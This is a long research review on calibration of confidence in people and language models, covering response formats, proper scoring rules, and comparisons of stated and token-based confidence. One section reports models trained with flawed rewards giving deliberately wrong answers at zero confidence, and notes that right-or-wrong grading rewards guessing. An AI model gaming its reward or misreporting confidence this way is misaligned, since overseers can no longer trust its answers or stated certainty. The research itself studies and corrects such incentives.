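Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson found in 1999 that people's overconfidence depends on the response format, and called the effect format dependence. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, describe overconfidence as close to zero in the half-range format, slight in the full-range format and extreme in the interval format. When people gave intervals that they were 100% certain contained the true value, often only about 40% of the intervals did.

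A weakness of the 1999 comparison was that the tasks differed in more than the form of the answer. The probability questions concerned one side of a cut-off (more than 10 million), while the intervals had two ends. Hansson and colleagues removed this difference by having 20 students produce intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 each at 50%, 75% and 100% certainty, and another 20 judge how likely each of those intervals was to contain the true figure. The judges were overconfident by about 10 points, significantly less than the producers. When the judges then produced intervals for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two experiments in which judging intervals instead of producing them almost eliminated overconfidence.

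### How noise produces both overconfidence and underconfidence

Psychologists who studied how people revise their opinions found that people were underconfident, while those who studied calibration found that they were overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, pointed out that the two groups analysed their data in opposite directions. The first group averaged the probabilities people reported for each objective probability, while the second calculated how often events happened for each reported probability. If reports contain random error, the same data can produce both results.

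An imaginary forecaster knows the exact probability of each of 300 events. A hundred have a probability of 0.1, a hundred 0.5 and a hundred 0.9. The forecaster reports on a scale with only these three values and sometimes reports a neighbouring value by mistake. When the true probability is 0.5, the forecaster reports 0.9 in 20% of cases and 0.1 in another 20%. When it is 0.1 or 0.9, the only neighbouring value is 0.5, which the forecaster reports in 20% of cases.

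| Objective probability | Reported as 0.1 | Reported as 0.5 | Reported as 0.9 | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0.82 |
| **Expected share that happen** | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | |

The bottom row shows the calibration analysis. Of the 100 events the forecaster reported at 0.9, 80 had a true probability of 0.9 and 20 had a true probability of 0.5, so the share that happen is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. This looks like overconfidence because 0.82 is below the reported 0.9.

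The last column shows the analysis used in research on revising opinions. Of the 100 events with a probability of 0.9, the forecaster reports 80 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.5. The average report is also 0.82, which makes the forecaster seem too cautious. Yet the private judgments were perfect, and from either result we can infer only that the reports are noisy.

Anyone acting on the forecasts should still use the bottom row, because a reported 90% corresponds to only an 82% chance. But that row doesn't show that the forecaster's beliefs are too strong.

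Noise can also create a difference between formats. Suppose an analyst scores the same reports as full-range answers, counting a report of 0.1 as 0.9 confidence that the event will not happen. Average confidence is 0.77 and the forecaster is right 71% of the time, so overconfidence is about 5 points. Now suppose the forecaster uses the half-range format, always picks the more likely outcome, and makes errors only when rating confidence, which cannot go below 0.5. Average confidence is 0.74 and accuracy is 77%, so the same forecaster is underconfident by about 3 points. The difference is in the same direction as the one found in people, but errors of this size cannot explain why 60% of the true values fall outside intervals that people call certain.

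Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, fitted a model with such errors to almost 40,000 half-range answers from their laboratory. The model's calibration curve typically differed from the observed curve by only 0.03. Because they fitted the model to the same data, this shows that noise can produce the observed curve, but not whether it did.

Single replies from a language model are noisy too, so a calibration curve built from them will show some of this spurious overconfidence unless researchers average over many replies.

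### Asking how many answers were right

Researchers can also ask people how many of their answers were right, instead of how sure they are of each one. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) used both formats with 80 students at the University of Konstanz. The students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two West German cities was larger. The researchers drew the cities at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used every possible pair, so these questions were not chosen for being tricky. The students rated their confidence in each answer on a half-range scale and, after every 50 questions, estimated how many they had got right.

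A second experiment repeated the comparison with 97 new students, who were told explicitly that X% of the answers they rated at X% should be correct. The table gives percentages, and its figures for the second experiment cover only the students who again made an estimate after every 50 questions.

| Experiment and questions | Answers right | Average confidence | Estimated share right |
|---|---|---|---|
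| First, general knowledge | 52.9 | 66.7 | about 51 |
| First, random city pairs | 71.7 | 70.8 | about 53 |
| Second, general knowledge | 56.8 | 71.0 | 52.0 |
| Second, random city pairs | 74.5 | 79.2 | 63.5 |

The students in the first experiment were overconfident by 13.8 points when they rated single answers to general-knowledge questions, but they underestimated how many they had got right by only about 1 in 50. On the city questions, their ratings of single answers showed no overconfidence, and they underestimated how many they had got right by about 9 in 50.

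In the first experiment, the students' estimates rose by less than 3 points between the two sets of questions, while their accuracy rose by almost 19. They seem to have expected to get about half the answers right on any quiz, and on the general-knowledge questions they did. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that people judge frequencies well and single cases badly. Gigerenzer and colleagues explicitly reject the general claim that asking for frequencies makes people more accurate. Other psychologists had suggested that it does, or that it makes people more consistent, for instance by reducing the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together more likely than one of them alone).

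Their explanation is that students use different knowledge to answer the two questions. To compare two cities, a student looks for a cue, such as whether only one of them has a team in the top football league. In such pairs, the city with the team was larger 91% of the time, so a student who has learned this from experience will be about 91% confident. If someone then selects the pairs in which the cue points to the wrong city, confidence stays at 91% and accuracy falls. To estimate how many answers were right, the student instead thinks of past results on similar tests.

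Students may simply have had a single feeling of confidence and expressed it differently on the two scales. The formats would then differ only in offset and slope, as described in the previous section. Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this by having some students estimate their score after every two questions, when they could easily remember their confidence in each. The gap between average confidence and estimated score shrank from 18.9 to 6.9 points on the general knowledge questions and from 15.7 to 3.3 on the city questions. A fixed difference between scales should not depend on how many questions the estimate covers, so this result favours the view that students drew on different information.

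Interviews after the experiment also support this. Sixty-seven of the 97 students estimated that fewer than 100% of the answers they had rated at 100% were right. Most explained that they had been completely sure of each answer, but knew that some would turn out wrong and could not tell which. Anyone who calls either the 100% rating or the lower estimate the student's real credence has to explain why the other is not.

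Gigerenzer and colleagues also tried two remedies in the first experiment. Warning half the students about overconfidence made no difference to their ratings. Offering a prize for the best performance raised confidence by an average of 3.6 points without improving accuracy. Changing the questions or the form of the answer had much larger effects.

### How much bias is left

Critics replied that the random city questions were simply easier. Psychologists knew of a hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so an easy set could hide a real bias. Gigerenzer and colleagues had picked out 50 city questions as difficult as the general-knowledge ones, and overconfidence returned. They took this as evidence that selection causes overconfidence, but the result fits the critics' explanation equally well. Several later studies with difficult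 questions also found overconfidence.

Juslin and colleagues argued that much of the hard-easy effect comes from how researchers calculate it. Confidence on a half-range scale can't go below 50%, so a person who gets 50% right can only err toward overconfidence, while a person who gets everything right can only err toward underconfidence. The overconfidence score is also average confidence minus accuracy, so chance variation in accuracy changes the score. Suppose four people are all 75% confident and would be right 75% of the time in the long run. If two happen to get 80% right and the other two 70%, the first two appear underconfident by 5 points and the others overconfident by 5. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for both problems across many studies, the hard-easy effect almost vanished. Randomly sampled questions still gave different results from specially selected ones, and differences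 in difficulty did not explain this. The researchers found very little evidence of a bias in how people think when they choose between two answers.

Other evidence suggests that noise and selection do not fully explain overconfidence. *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) reports three experiments designed to separate systematic effects from those that are statistically inevitable when judgments are imperfect. Systematic effects remained. Hansson and colleagues cite these results as further evidence that intervals are especially prone to overconfidence.

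Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, accept that the overconfidence in intervals is real and try to explain it. On their account, people describe the examples they remember accurately, but treat a small sample as if it were the whole population. Asked about Burma, a person might recall the populations of three other Asian countries and give the range from the smallest to the largest as certain to contain the answer. But if Burma is as likely as any of the other three to be the smallest or largest of the four, it falls outside that range half the time. With $n$ remembered countries, the chance that it falls inside is

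$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

which is 0.5 for three countries and still only 0.75 for seven. Simulations by Hansson and colleagues, using the real populations of 188 countries, also gave about one half for three. Narrower intervals have the same problem. With four remembered values from a bell-shaped distribution, the middle 50% of the sample captures an average of only 34% of the population, because small samples are too bunched together and often off-centre.

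Judging someone else's interval avoids most of this. The limits are already fixed when the judge recalls examples, and on average the share of those examples that falls inside them is close to the true share. The model predicts that this advantage would disappear if people judged their own intervals with the same few examples in mind. The experiments by Hansson and colleagues did not test this, since the students judged intervals that other students had made. The model also predicted almost no overconfidence among the judges, but they showed about 10 points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that this is because the two groups recalled some of the same countries.

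They say that this process involves limited knowledge but no bias. The memories are unbiased, but a person who understood sampling would widen the interval, so the answer is still a mistake and can have serious consequences. For a forecast of interest rates, they advise giving the banker a range and asking how likely the rate is to fall within it, instead of asking the banker for a range.

### Claims that need a format

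Whether people are overconfident about what they know depends on the response format and how the questions were chosen. For choices between two answers, the evidence supports the claim that people's average confidence exceeds their accuracy when someone has selected the questions for difficulty, but is close to it when the questions are a random sample from a familiar subject. The general claim that people are overconfident holds for intervals they produce themselves. Researchers need to correct for the ends of the scale before they can treat an increase in overconfidence with difficulty as evidence about thinking, and they need to specify both the set of questions and the format when they make claims about frequency estimates.

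A "full-range" format can mean rating a given statement from 0% to 100%, or choosing an answer first and then rating it on that scale. Gigerenzer and colleagues also tested a 0% to 100% scale, but their students chose an answer first and almost never went below 50%. For general knowledge questions, overconfidence was 14.4 points on that scale and 16.4 on the half-range scale. For the city questions, it was 3.7 points on the full scale and 1.8 on the half-range scale. These results do not contradict those of Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, whose full-range format did not ask people to choose an answer first.

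The dispute did not establish which format comes closest to what people believe. The half-range format gives the best calibration, but this does not show that it measures beliefs most accurately. The invented forecaster had perfect private judgments and still appeared slightly underconfident in this format, and a person biased towards overconfidence could appear perfectly calibrated in it if the noise happened to cancel the bias.

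## Proper scoring rules and what each reading is rewarded for

Statisticians and economists have tried to elicit people's beliefs by rewarding their reports under rules that make honesty most profitable, rather than by comparing response formats.

### Why squared error rewards honesty

The best-known of these rules comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that people had argued for more than half a century about how to check weather forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. If a forecaster has a credence of $p$ in rain and reports $r$, the Brier loss is $(1-r)^2$ if it rains and $r^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

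$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and $(r-p)^2$ is zero only when $r = p$, so the rule is proper. For example, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting 1.

Charging the plain difference instead of its square may seem just as fair, but the expected loss becomes

$$p(1-r) + (1-p)r = p + (1-2p)r$$

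With a credence of 0.7, the expected penalty for reporting $r$ is $0.7 - 0.4r$, which is 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1. Under this linear rule, anyone with a credence above 0.5 does best to report 1, so the researcher cannot tell a credence of 0.55 from one of 0.95.

The log score is also proper. The loss is $-\ln r$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-r)$ if it doesn't, and the slope of the expected loss, $-p/r + (1-p)/(1-r)$, is zero at $r = p$. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the report is 0.99 and the event doesn't happen, the loss is 0.98 under the Brier score, where the maximum is 1, and 4.6 under the log score, where a mistaken report of 1 gives an infinite loss.

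In 1971, the statistician Leonard Savage described a general way to construct proper scoring rules. It starts with any curve $G$ that bends upwards and the line that touches it at the reported probability $r$. The reward is the height of that line at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ expects a reward equal to the line's height at $p$. The line lies below the curve everywhere except at $r$, so the expected reward is highest when $r = p$. The curve $G(r) = r^2 - r$ gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and $G(r) = r\ln r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$ gives the log score. In 2007, Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery set out the theory for much more general forecasts, including intervals.

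### People who know the rule

The derivation assumes that people want to maximize their expected score. They must care about the score, be neutral towards risk, and either understand the rule or trust someone who tells them that honesty is the best strategy. Risk aversion alone can lead someone to misreport their credence. Suppose a researcher pays $10 minus $10 times the Brier loss, and a participant's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money. If the participant's credence is 0.8, their best report is about 0.74, which brings the two possible payments closer together.

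Hossain and Okui proposed a remedy in 2013, the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. The participant either wins the prize or doesn't, so anyone who wants it should simply maximise the chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on a question with a known answer. Students in Pittsburgh learned the chance that a red urn rather than a blue one had been selected, for example 8 in 10, and then reported how likely the red urn was. They only had to repeat the number. The prize was $8, and the rule gave these chances of winning it:

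| Report for red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance if red has a probability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The researchers told all the students that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw the chances of winning attached to each report, while another 60 did not. The students who saw these figures gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the true chance was not 0.5, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and most of the difference came from reports shifted towards 0.5. One student stuck to 50% at first because "you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways".

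The table shows why a false report is tempting. Changing the report from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue, but lowers the overall chance by only 1 point. For probabilities other than 0.5, a calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false reports to 39.8%, so poor arithmetic explains only part of the effect. Students' attitudes to risk did not predict who gave false reports. In another group, which learned the figures gradually through feedback, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two.

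Danz and colleagues then repeated an earlier study of why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants saw no figures, men were more confident than women about their rank, and this helped explain the difference in entry, as in the original study. The gap in confidence disappeared when participants saw the figures. A researcher who used only the second version would have concluded that confidence did not help explain the difference in entry, even though the scoring rule is proper in theory.

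Rewards can still improve reports. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rules that reward honesty outperformed rules that don't, and both outperformed asking without a reward. Their results suggest that people report best when they trust that honesty pays but don't see the payoff numbers. The problem also extends beyond one rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review the experimental tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

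### Pretraining rewards predictions of text

Training is the nearest equivalent of a reward for a language model, which cannot use a prize and receives nothing when a prompt announces a squared-error score. Training adjusts the model so that it produces better-scoring outputs more often. This does not require the model to want the score or understand the rule, so the psychological assumptions are unnecessary. However, it matters a great deal which output is scored.

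In pretraining, developers adjust a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They minimise the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is the log score with many possible outcomes instead of two. The best probability for a token is therefore the share of cases in which it follows the preceding text.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this tends to produce calibrated models. If the strings to which a model assigns high probability occur less often than predicted, scaling down all their probabilities by one factor would lower the loss, and a flexible model should have learned such a simple correction during training. The paper cites OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities of the options A to D were well calibrated after pretraining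 and much less so after reinforcement learning.

But these are probabilities of text. They match the probabilities of events only if the text reports events faithfully and in the right proportions, which may be roughly true of exam questions followed by their answers but is not true in general. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025), a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, cites the finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

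Wagner and Abend distinguish three tasks that call for different probabilities even from a perfect model. Consider again a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model continuing a story about the coin should write "heads" as often as writers do, which depends on their habits as well as on the coin. A model guessing the next toss should always write "heads", because this is right 70% of the time, whereas guessing heads on 70% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 58% of the time. A model stating the chance of heads should write "70%". The probability of the token "heads" does not estimate the coin's bias in any of these tasks, except by luck or when "heads" happens to appear in the text as often as the coin lands heads.

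The same goes for a question about a fair die. If a researcher asks for the probability of rolling a four, a model that is sure of the right answer gives the string "1/6" a probability close to 1. The model's credence in a four is the 1/6 stated in the string, and reading the string's probability as that credence would overstate it by a factor of about six.

The two are easiest to confuse in an experiment from *Certain but not Probable?* by Toney-Wails and Wails (2025). They asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to perform ten random acts, such as rolling a die, and reply only with the result. Both models answered "4" every time they rolled the die. GPT-4.1 gave that token an average probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair, and gave "heads" a probability of more than 0.99 for a fair coin. Yet in follow-up conversations, both models described the correct distributions.

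The study is small, with five samples per prompt and a few illustrative conversations. DeepSeek's figures are also odd. Its average probability for "4" was about 0.3 when the prompt omitted the word "fair", and a model sampling at that rate would have well under a 1% chance of producing five fours in a row, so the recorded probabilities probably did not generate the replies. GPT-4.1's results are still clear enough to show that a token probability can differ from a credence, since a credence of 0.96 in a four would be absurd and would contradict the model's own description of a die.

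### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model with a credence of $p$ in "True" writes "True" with probability $r$ and "False" otherwise. Its expected score is

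$$pr + (1-p)(1-r)$$

which is exactly 1 minus the expected loss under the linear rule. Right-or-wrong grading thus applies an improper rule to token probabilities, and the best probability for the likelier answer is 1, whether the credence is 0.55 or 0.95. This affects logit-based readings from a "Yes" or "No" as well as from open answers. Training rarely gets all the way there, partly because developers often add a penalty for straying from the pretrained model.

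For this reason, Wagner and Abend regard much of the reported overconfidence in token probabilities as a category error. Two models may both believe that an economist was probably born on 22 March 1958. One may give the date with a caveat and the other without, but if the aim is accuracy, both should always give that date. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* compares how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model generates it, and Wagner and Abend criticise it for treating a gap between the two as a failure to convey uncertainty. In their view, unless someone trains a separate estimator, the theoretically sound way to get the probability of an event is to have the model state it.

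Asking a model to state its probability is sound only in the sense that an accurate number would correctly answer the question. Wagner and Abend admit that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and they attribute this to the model's limitations, not to the task. But the training objective can also cause poor calibration. If the model writes an answer and a confidence, and the grader looks only at the answer, the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. It then depends on pretraining and the side effects of other training.

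The same grading discourages a model from admitting ignorance. As Kalai and colleagues point out, "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's credence in its answer is above 0.9. The choice format of Ghosh and colleagues is the same rule with a target of two thirds. A single decision to answer or abstain shows only whether the credence is above or below the target.

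### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the stated number itself under a proper rule. Their model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and it receives

$$R = x - (q - x)^2$$

where $x$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 0.9 loses 0.81. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence is $q = p$, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best to pick the answer that is most likely to be right.

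They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. To create real uncertainty, they removed at least one needed paragraph from two thirds of the questions. The table compares several readings on HotpotQA and gives the average ECE on six other question sets.

| Reading | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
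| Stated confidence before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence after right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Token probability of the answer, same model | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Estimate by a second model trained on those answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence after reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

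After right-or-wrong training, the model's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, which is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on it. Adding the Brier term reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. When the researchers instead prompted the right-or-wrong model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only to 0.34.

The token probabilities fit Wagner and Abend's argument only in part. They were far too high, which Damani and colleagues explain by noting that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so little uncertainty remains when it writes the answer down. But they ranked right and wrong answers better than any other reading in the table, so they still carried information about which answers to trust. In the same researchers' experiments on mathematics, however, the AUROC of the token probabilities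 was only 0.52.

The correctness term in the reward is essential. Under the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right has an expected loss of $p(1-p)$, which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. The model can therefore get a perfect score by answering nonsense with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier score or the log score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every question set.

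Even with a correctness term, a reward can give the Brier term too much weight. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward for an honest report is $p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and one half. On hard questions, the model then does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns a reward of 0. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, a model trained with the doubled term got 53% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right, compared with 63% and 21% under a right-or-wrong reward. On one set of mathematics problems the model gave up almost entirely, while on another its accuracy hardly changed. Some models trained with faulty rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

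Tan and colleagues also connect this work to the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues. If a model's stated confidence $q$ determines whether it answers or abstains at every possible target, and its reward is a weighted average of the results, then the reward always favors honest reports and never favors deliberate mistakes. When the weight on target $t$ is $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, the reward Damani and colleagues used.

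### Judge-extracted readings have no rule of their own

Neither right-or-wrong grading nor the Brier term scores the confidence that a second model, the judge, infers from the first model's prose. Pretraining rewards the first model for writing as people write, and developers who train on human ratings reward whatever tone the raters prefer. If raters like assured answers, the model will learn to sound assured, and the judge will read high confidence into its text. The judge's training doesn't correct for this either, because the first model's credence isn't available as a correct answer to grade the judge against.

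Developers could create such a reward. Damani and colleagues mention earlier work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, in which a "speaker" model's reward depended on how confident a "listener" model inferred it to be. If developers used a Brier score to compare the listener's probability with the outcome, the speaker would do best to choose words that the listener converts into the right probability. This incentive would hold only for that listener. If the listener takes "probably" to mean 0.6 while most readers take it to mean 0.75, the speaker would learn to write "probably" when its answers are right 60% of the time, and most readers would find it overconfident.

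A Brier term on the final confidence also leaves earlier text unscored, so it gives the model no direct incentive to state an accurate probability at the start of its reasoning, where He and colleagues measured the prior belief. *RL-ARC* (2026) goes somewhat further by using the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final prediction.

### What a proper rule leaves open

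If training with a suitable reward fully succeeded, the stated number would be the best estimate of the chance that the answer is right, given the information the model bases it on. This applies only to the output the developers scored, on the kinds of question they used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls such a reward the correct incentive for calibration but not a guarantee of it, since limited data, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar questions can all make calibration worse. The ECE of 0.21 on other question sets in the table above supports this. On unfamiliar questions, the model of Damani and colleagues also gave mutually exclusive answers confidences that added up to more than 1.

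Different proper rules can also lead to different numbers in practice. The best report is the same under all of them, but some penalize overstating a probability more than understating it, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with a range of proper rules and found that rules with a lighter penalty for overconfidence generally produced more overconfident models. A difference in average stated confidence between two models may therefore come from the rewards their developers chose.

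The larger gap is between the report and the credence behind it. When a researcher pays a person under a proper rule, the person already has a credence, and the payment is meant to affect only what they report. Training changes the model itself. It may teach the model to report a credence it already had, change that credence, or build a new mechanism that estimates how often answers of this kind are right. The last possibility is realistic, since the second model in the table reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA after seeing only the questions and the first model's written solutions. A model could learn to assess its own answers in the same way, while a different internal state determined which answer it gave. These cases would all earn the same score, so telling them apart takes evidence about what the model uses to produce its answers, such as results from the tests of internal representations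 that Herrmann and Levinstein propose.

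## Stated and token-based confidence in the same answers

Researchers disagree about whether to trust the confidence a model states or the confidence they compute from its token probabilities. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated for most of the models they tested. With GPT-4 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for the frequency of the answer in ten samples. The advantage depended on the model and the prompt. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Claude 1's stated confidence was less well calibrated than its answer frequencies (0.265 against 0.216). On the same questions, gpt-3.5-turbo's stated confidence was better calibrated than its frequencies when the researchers asked for it together with the answer, but not when they asked afterwards.

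Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had four models answer questions that people had typed into Google and add the word "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. For the token-based judgment, they averaged the log probabilities of each answer's tokens and counted the answer as certain if the average was above a cut-off. They used the cut-off that worked best on a fifth of the questions. They counted how often each judgment matched the result (certain and right, or uncertain and wrong). For ChatGPT, the token-based judgment matched 67% of the time and the stated one 53%.

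The token-based advantage was larger on less common questions. When ChatGPT had to name a celebrity's mother or father, the token-based judgment matched whether the answer was correct in 77% of cases, and the stated one in 62%. When it had to name a child of that parent, which is harder, the figures were 88% and 68%. But ChatGPT got only 13% of the harder questions right, so calling every answer uncertain would have matched in 87% of cases. Much of the wider margin therefore comes from the cut-off, which the researchers had fitted to a hard set of questions. The parent questions are better evidence for token probabilities, because calling every answer certain, or every answer uncertain, would have matched in at most 58% of those cases.

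Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested a third method, agreement among sampled answers, and found it worked better than stated confidence. They sampled five answers to each question from GPT-3.5. On school mathematics problems, agreement had an AUROC of 0.927, against 0.548 for confidence stated in a single reply. The averages over five question sets were 0.730 and 0.564. Agreement also had a lower average ECE (0.187 against 0.250), although prompting for several guesses reduced the ECE of stated confidence to 0.178. In a separate test on GPT-3, token probabilities did slightly better than stated confidence.

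These studies used different models, questions and measures, and they did not always compare two scores for the same answer. In Tian and colleagues' study, for example, each method produced its own answer as well as its own confidence, so a difference between methods could come from the answers or from the confidence scores.

### The same answers in three contexts

Kim and Kang removed this problem by keeping the answers fixed. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, which were TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and a group of four MMLU subjects. Each of the 20 settings, or pairs of model and question set, has between 734 and 1,155 answers. The models answered Tian and colleagues' one-stage prompt with a short guess and a probability. Kim and Kang stored both and marked each guess right or wrong.

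They then fed each model some text followed by its stored guess, and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of the guess. Only the text before the guess changed:

- In the bare context, the user's message contains the question and the word "Answer:", and the guess opens the model's reply.
- In the Answer slot, the message contains only the question, and the reply opens with "Answer:" and then the guess.
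- In the Guess slot, the message contains the full request for a guess and a probability, and the reply opens with "Guess:" and then the guess. This is where the model originally wrote it.

Throughout, Kim and Kang follow what they call the alignment rule, which requires the stated confidence, the token score and the mark to refer to the same answer. Computing the token score for the reference answer instead of the model's own answer breaks this rule. In the Guess slot, doing so lowered the average token score from 0.732 to 0.273, yet the score appeared to separate right answers from wrong ones better, with its AUROC rising from 0.757 to 0.783. This improvement is useless in practice because anyone who has the reference answer already knows whether the model is right.

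The table gives averages over the 20 settings.

| | Token score, bare context | Token score, Answer slot | Token score, Guess slot | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.297 | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.549 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

For the same answers with the same marks, the average token score rose from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the Guess slot. The models looked underconfident in the bare context, where the score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings, but overconfident in the Guess slot, where it was above accuracy in all 20.

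This reversal doesn't show in the average ECE because the errors in the two contexts are about equally large but in opposite directions. Within a setting, the gap between the ECE of stated confidence and that of the token score changed by 0.287 on average between contexts, nearly the gap's average size in the bare context (0.304). Which context gives the better ECE depends largely on how often the model is right. If accuracy is 0.6, the bare context's average score of 0.149 is 0.45 too low, while the Guess slot's 0.732 is 0.13 too high. If accuracy is 0.3, the same scores are 0.15 too low and 0.43 too high. The token score was better calibrated in the Guess slot in 8 of the 10 settings with accuracy above one half, and in none of the settings with accuracy below one half.

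The change in AUROC is more serious because it means the context changed the order of the answers, which merely stretching or shifting the scale would not do. In all 20 settings, the token score ranked the answers better in the Guess slot than in the bare context. On average, the token score's AUROC was 0.134 lower than that of stated confidence in the bare context and 0.055 higher in the Guess slot.

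Kim and Kang call a reversal resolved if the 95% intervals for the gap exclude zero in both contexts. By this test, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 settings under ECE and 8 under AUROC. Another 5 reversals under AUROC could be noise.

The direction of the AUROC result fits the earlier disagreement. Tian and colleagues, whose results favoured stated confidence, sampled their baseline answers from a prompt that did not request confidence. Ni and colleagues, whose results favoured token probabilities, read their token scores from a prompt that did. This difference in prompts may explain part of the conflict, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to say how much. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 published studies. Nine took the probabilities from a prompt that did not request confidence, and six from a prompt that did. For four of the 15, the papers did not state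 which kind of prompt was used, so Kim and Kang inferred it from the method.

### Which words in the prompt matter

Most of the shift comes from the instruction to give only a short guess, not from the request for confidence. Kim and Kang changed the prompt one piece at a time, starting from the Answer slot, where the token score had an AUROC of 0.549. Adding the short-guess instruction raised it to 0.722, and the remaining changes, including the request for a probability, raised it to 0.757. In a comparison that isolated the request, adding it left the AUROC almost unchanged but raised the average token score from 0.663 to 0.732.

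A likely reason is that a chat model tends to answer a plain question in a full sentence. The reply is then unlikely to begin with the bare name "Canberra", even if the model is highly confident of the fact, so the probability of that name partly reflects wording. An instruction to be brief removes much of the uncertainty about wording, so more of what remains is about which answer is right.

Two researchers who both avoid mentioning confidence in their prompts can still disagree about which method is better. Switching from the Answer slot to the prompt with the short-guess instruction changed the better method in 4 settings under ECE and 3 under AUROC, counting only resolved reversals. There were no resolved reversals between that prompt and the Guess slot.

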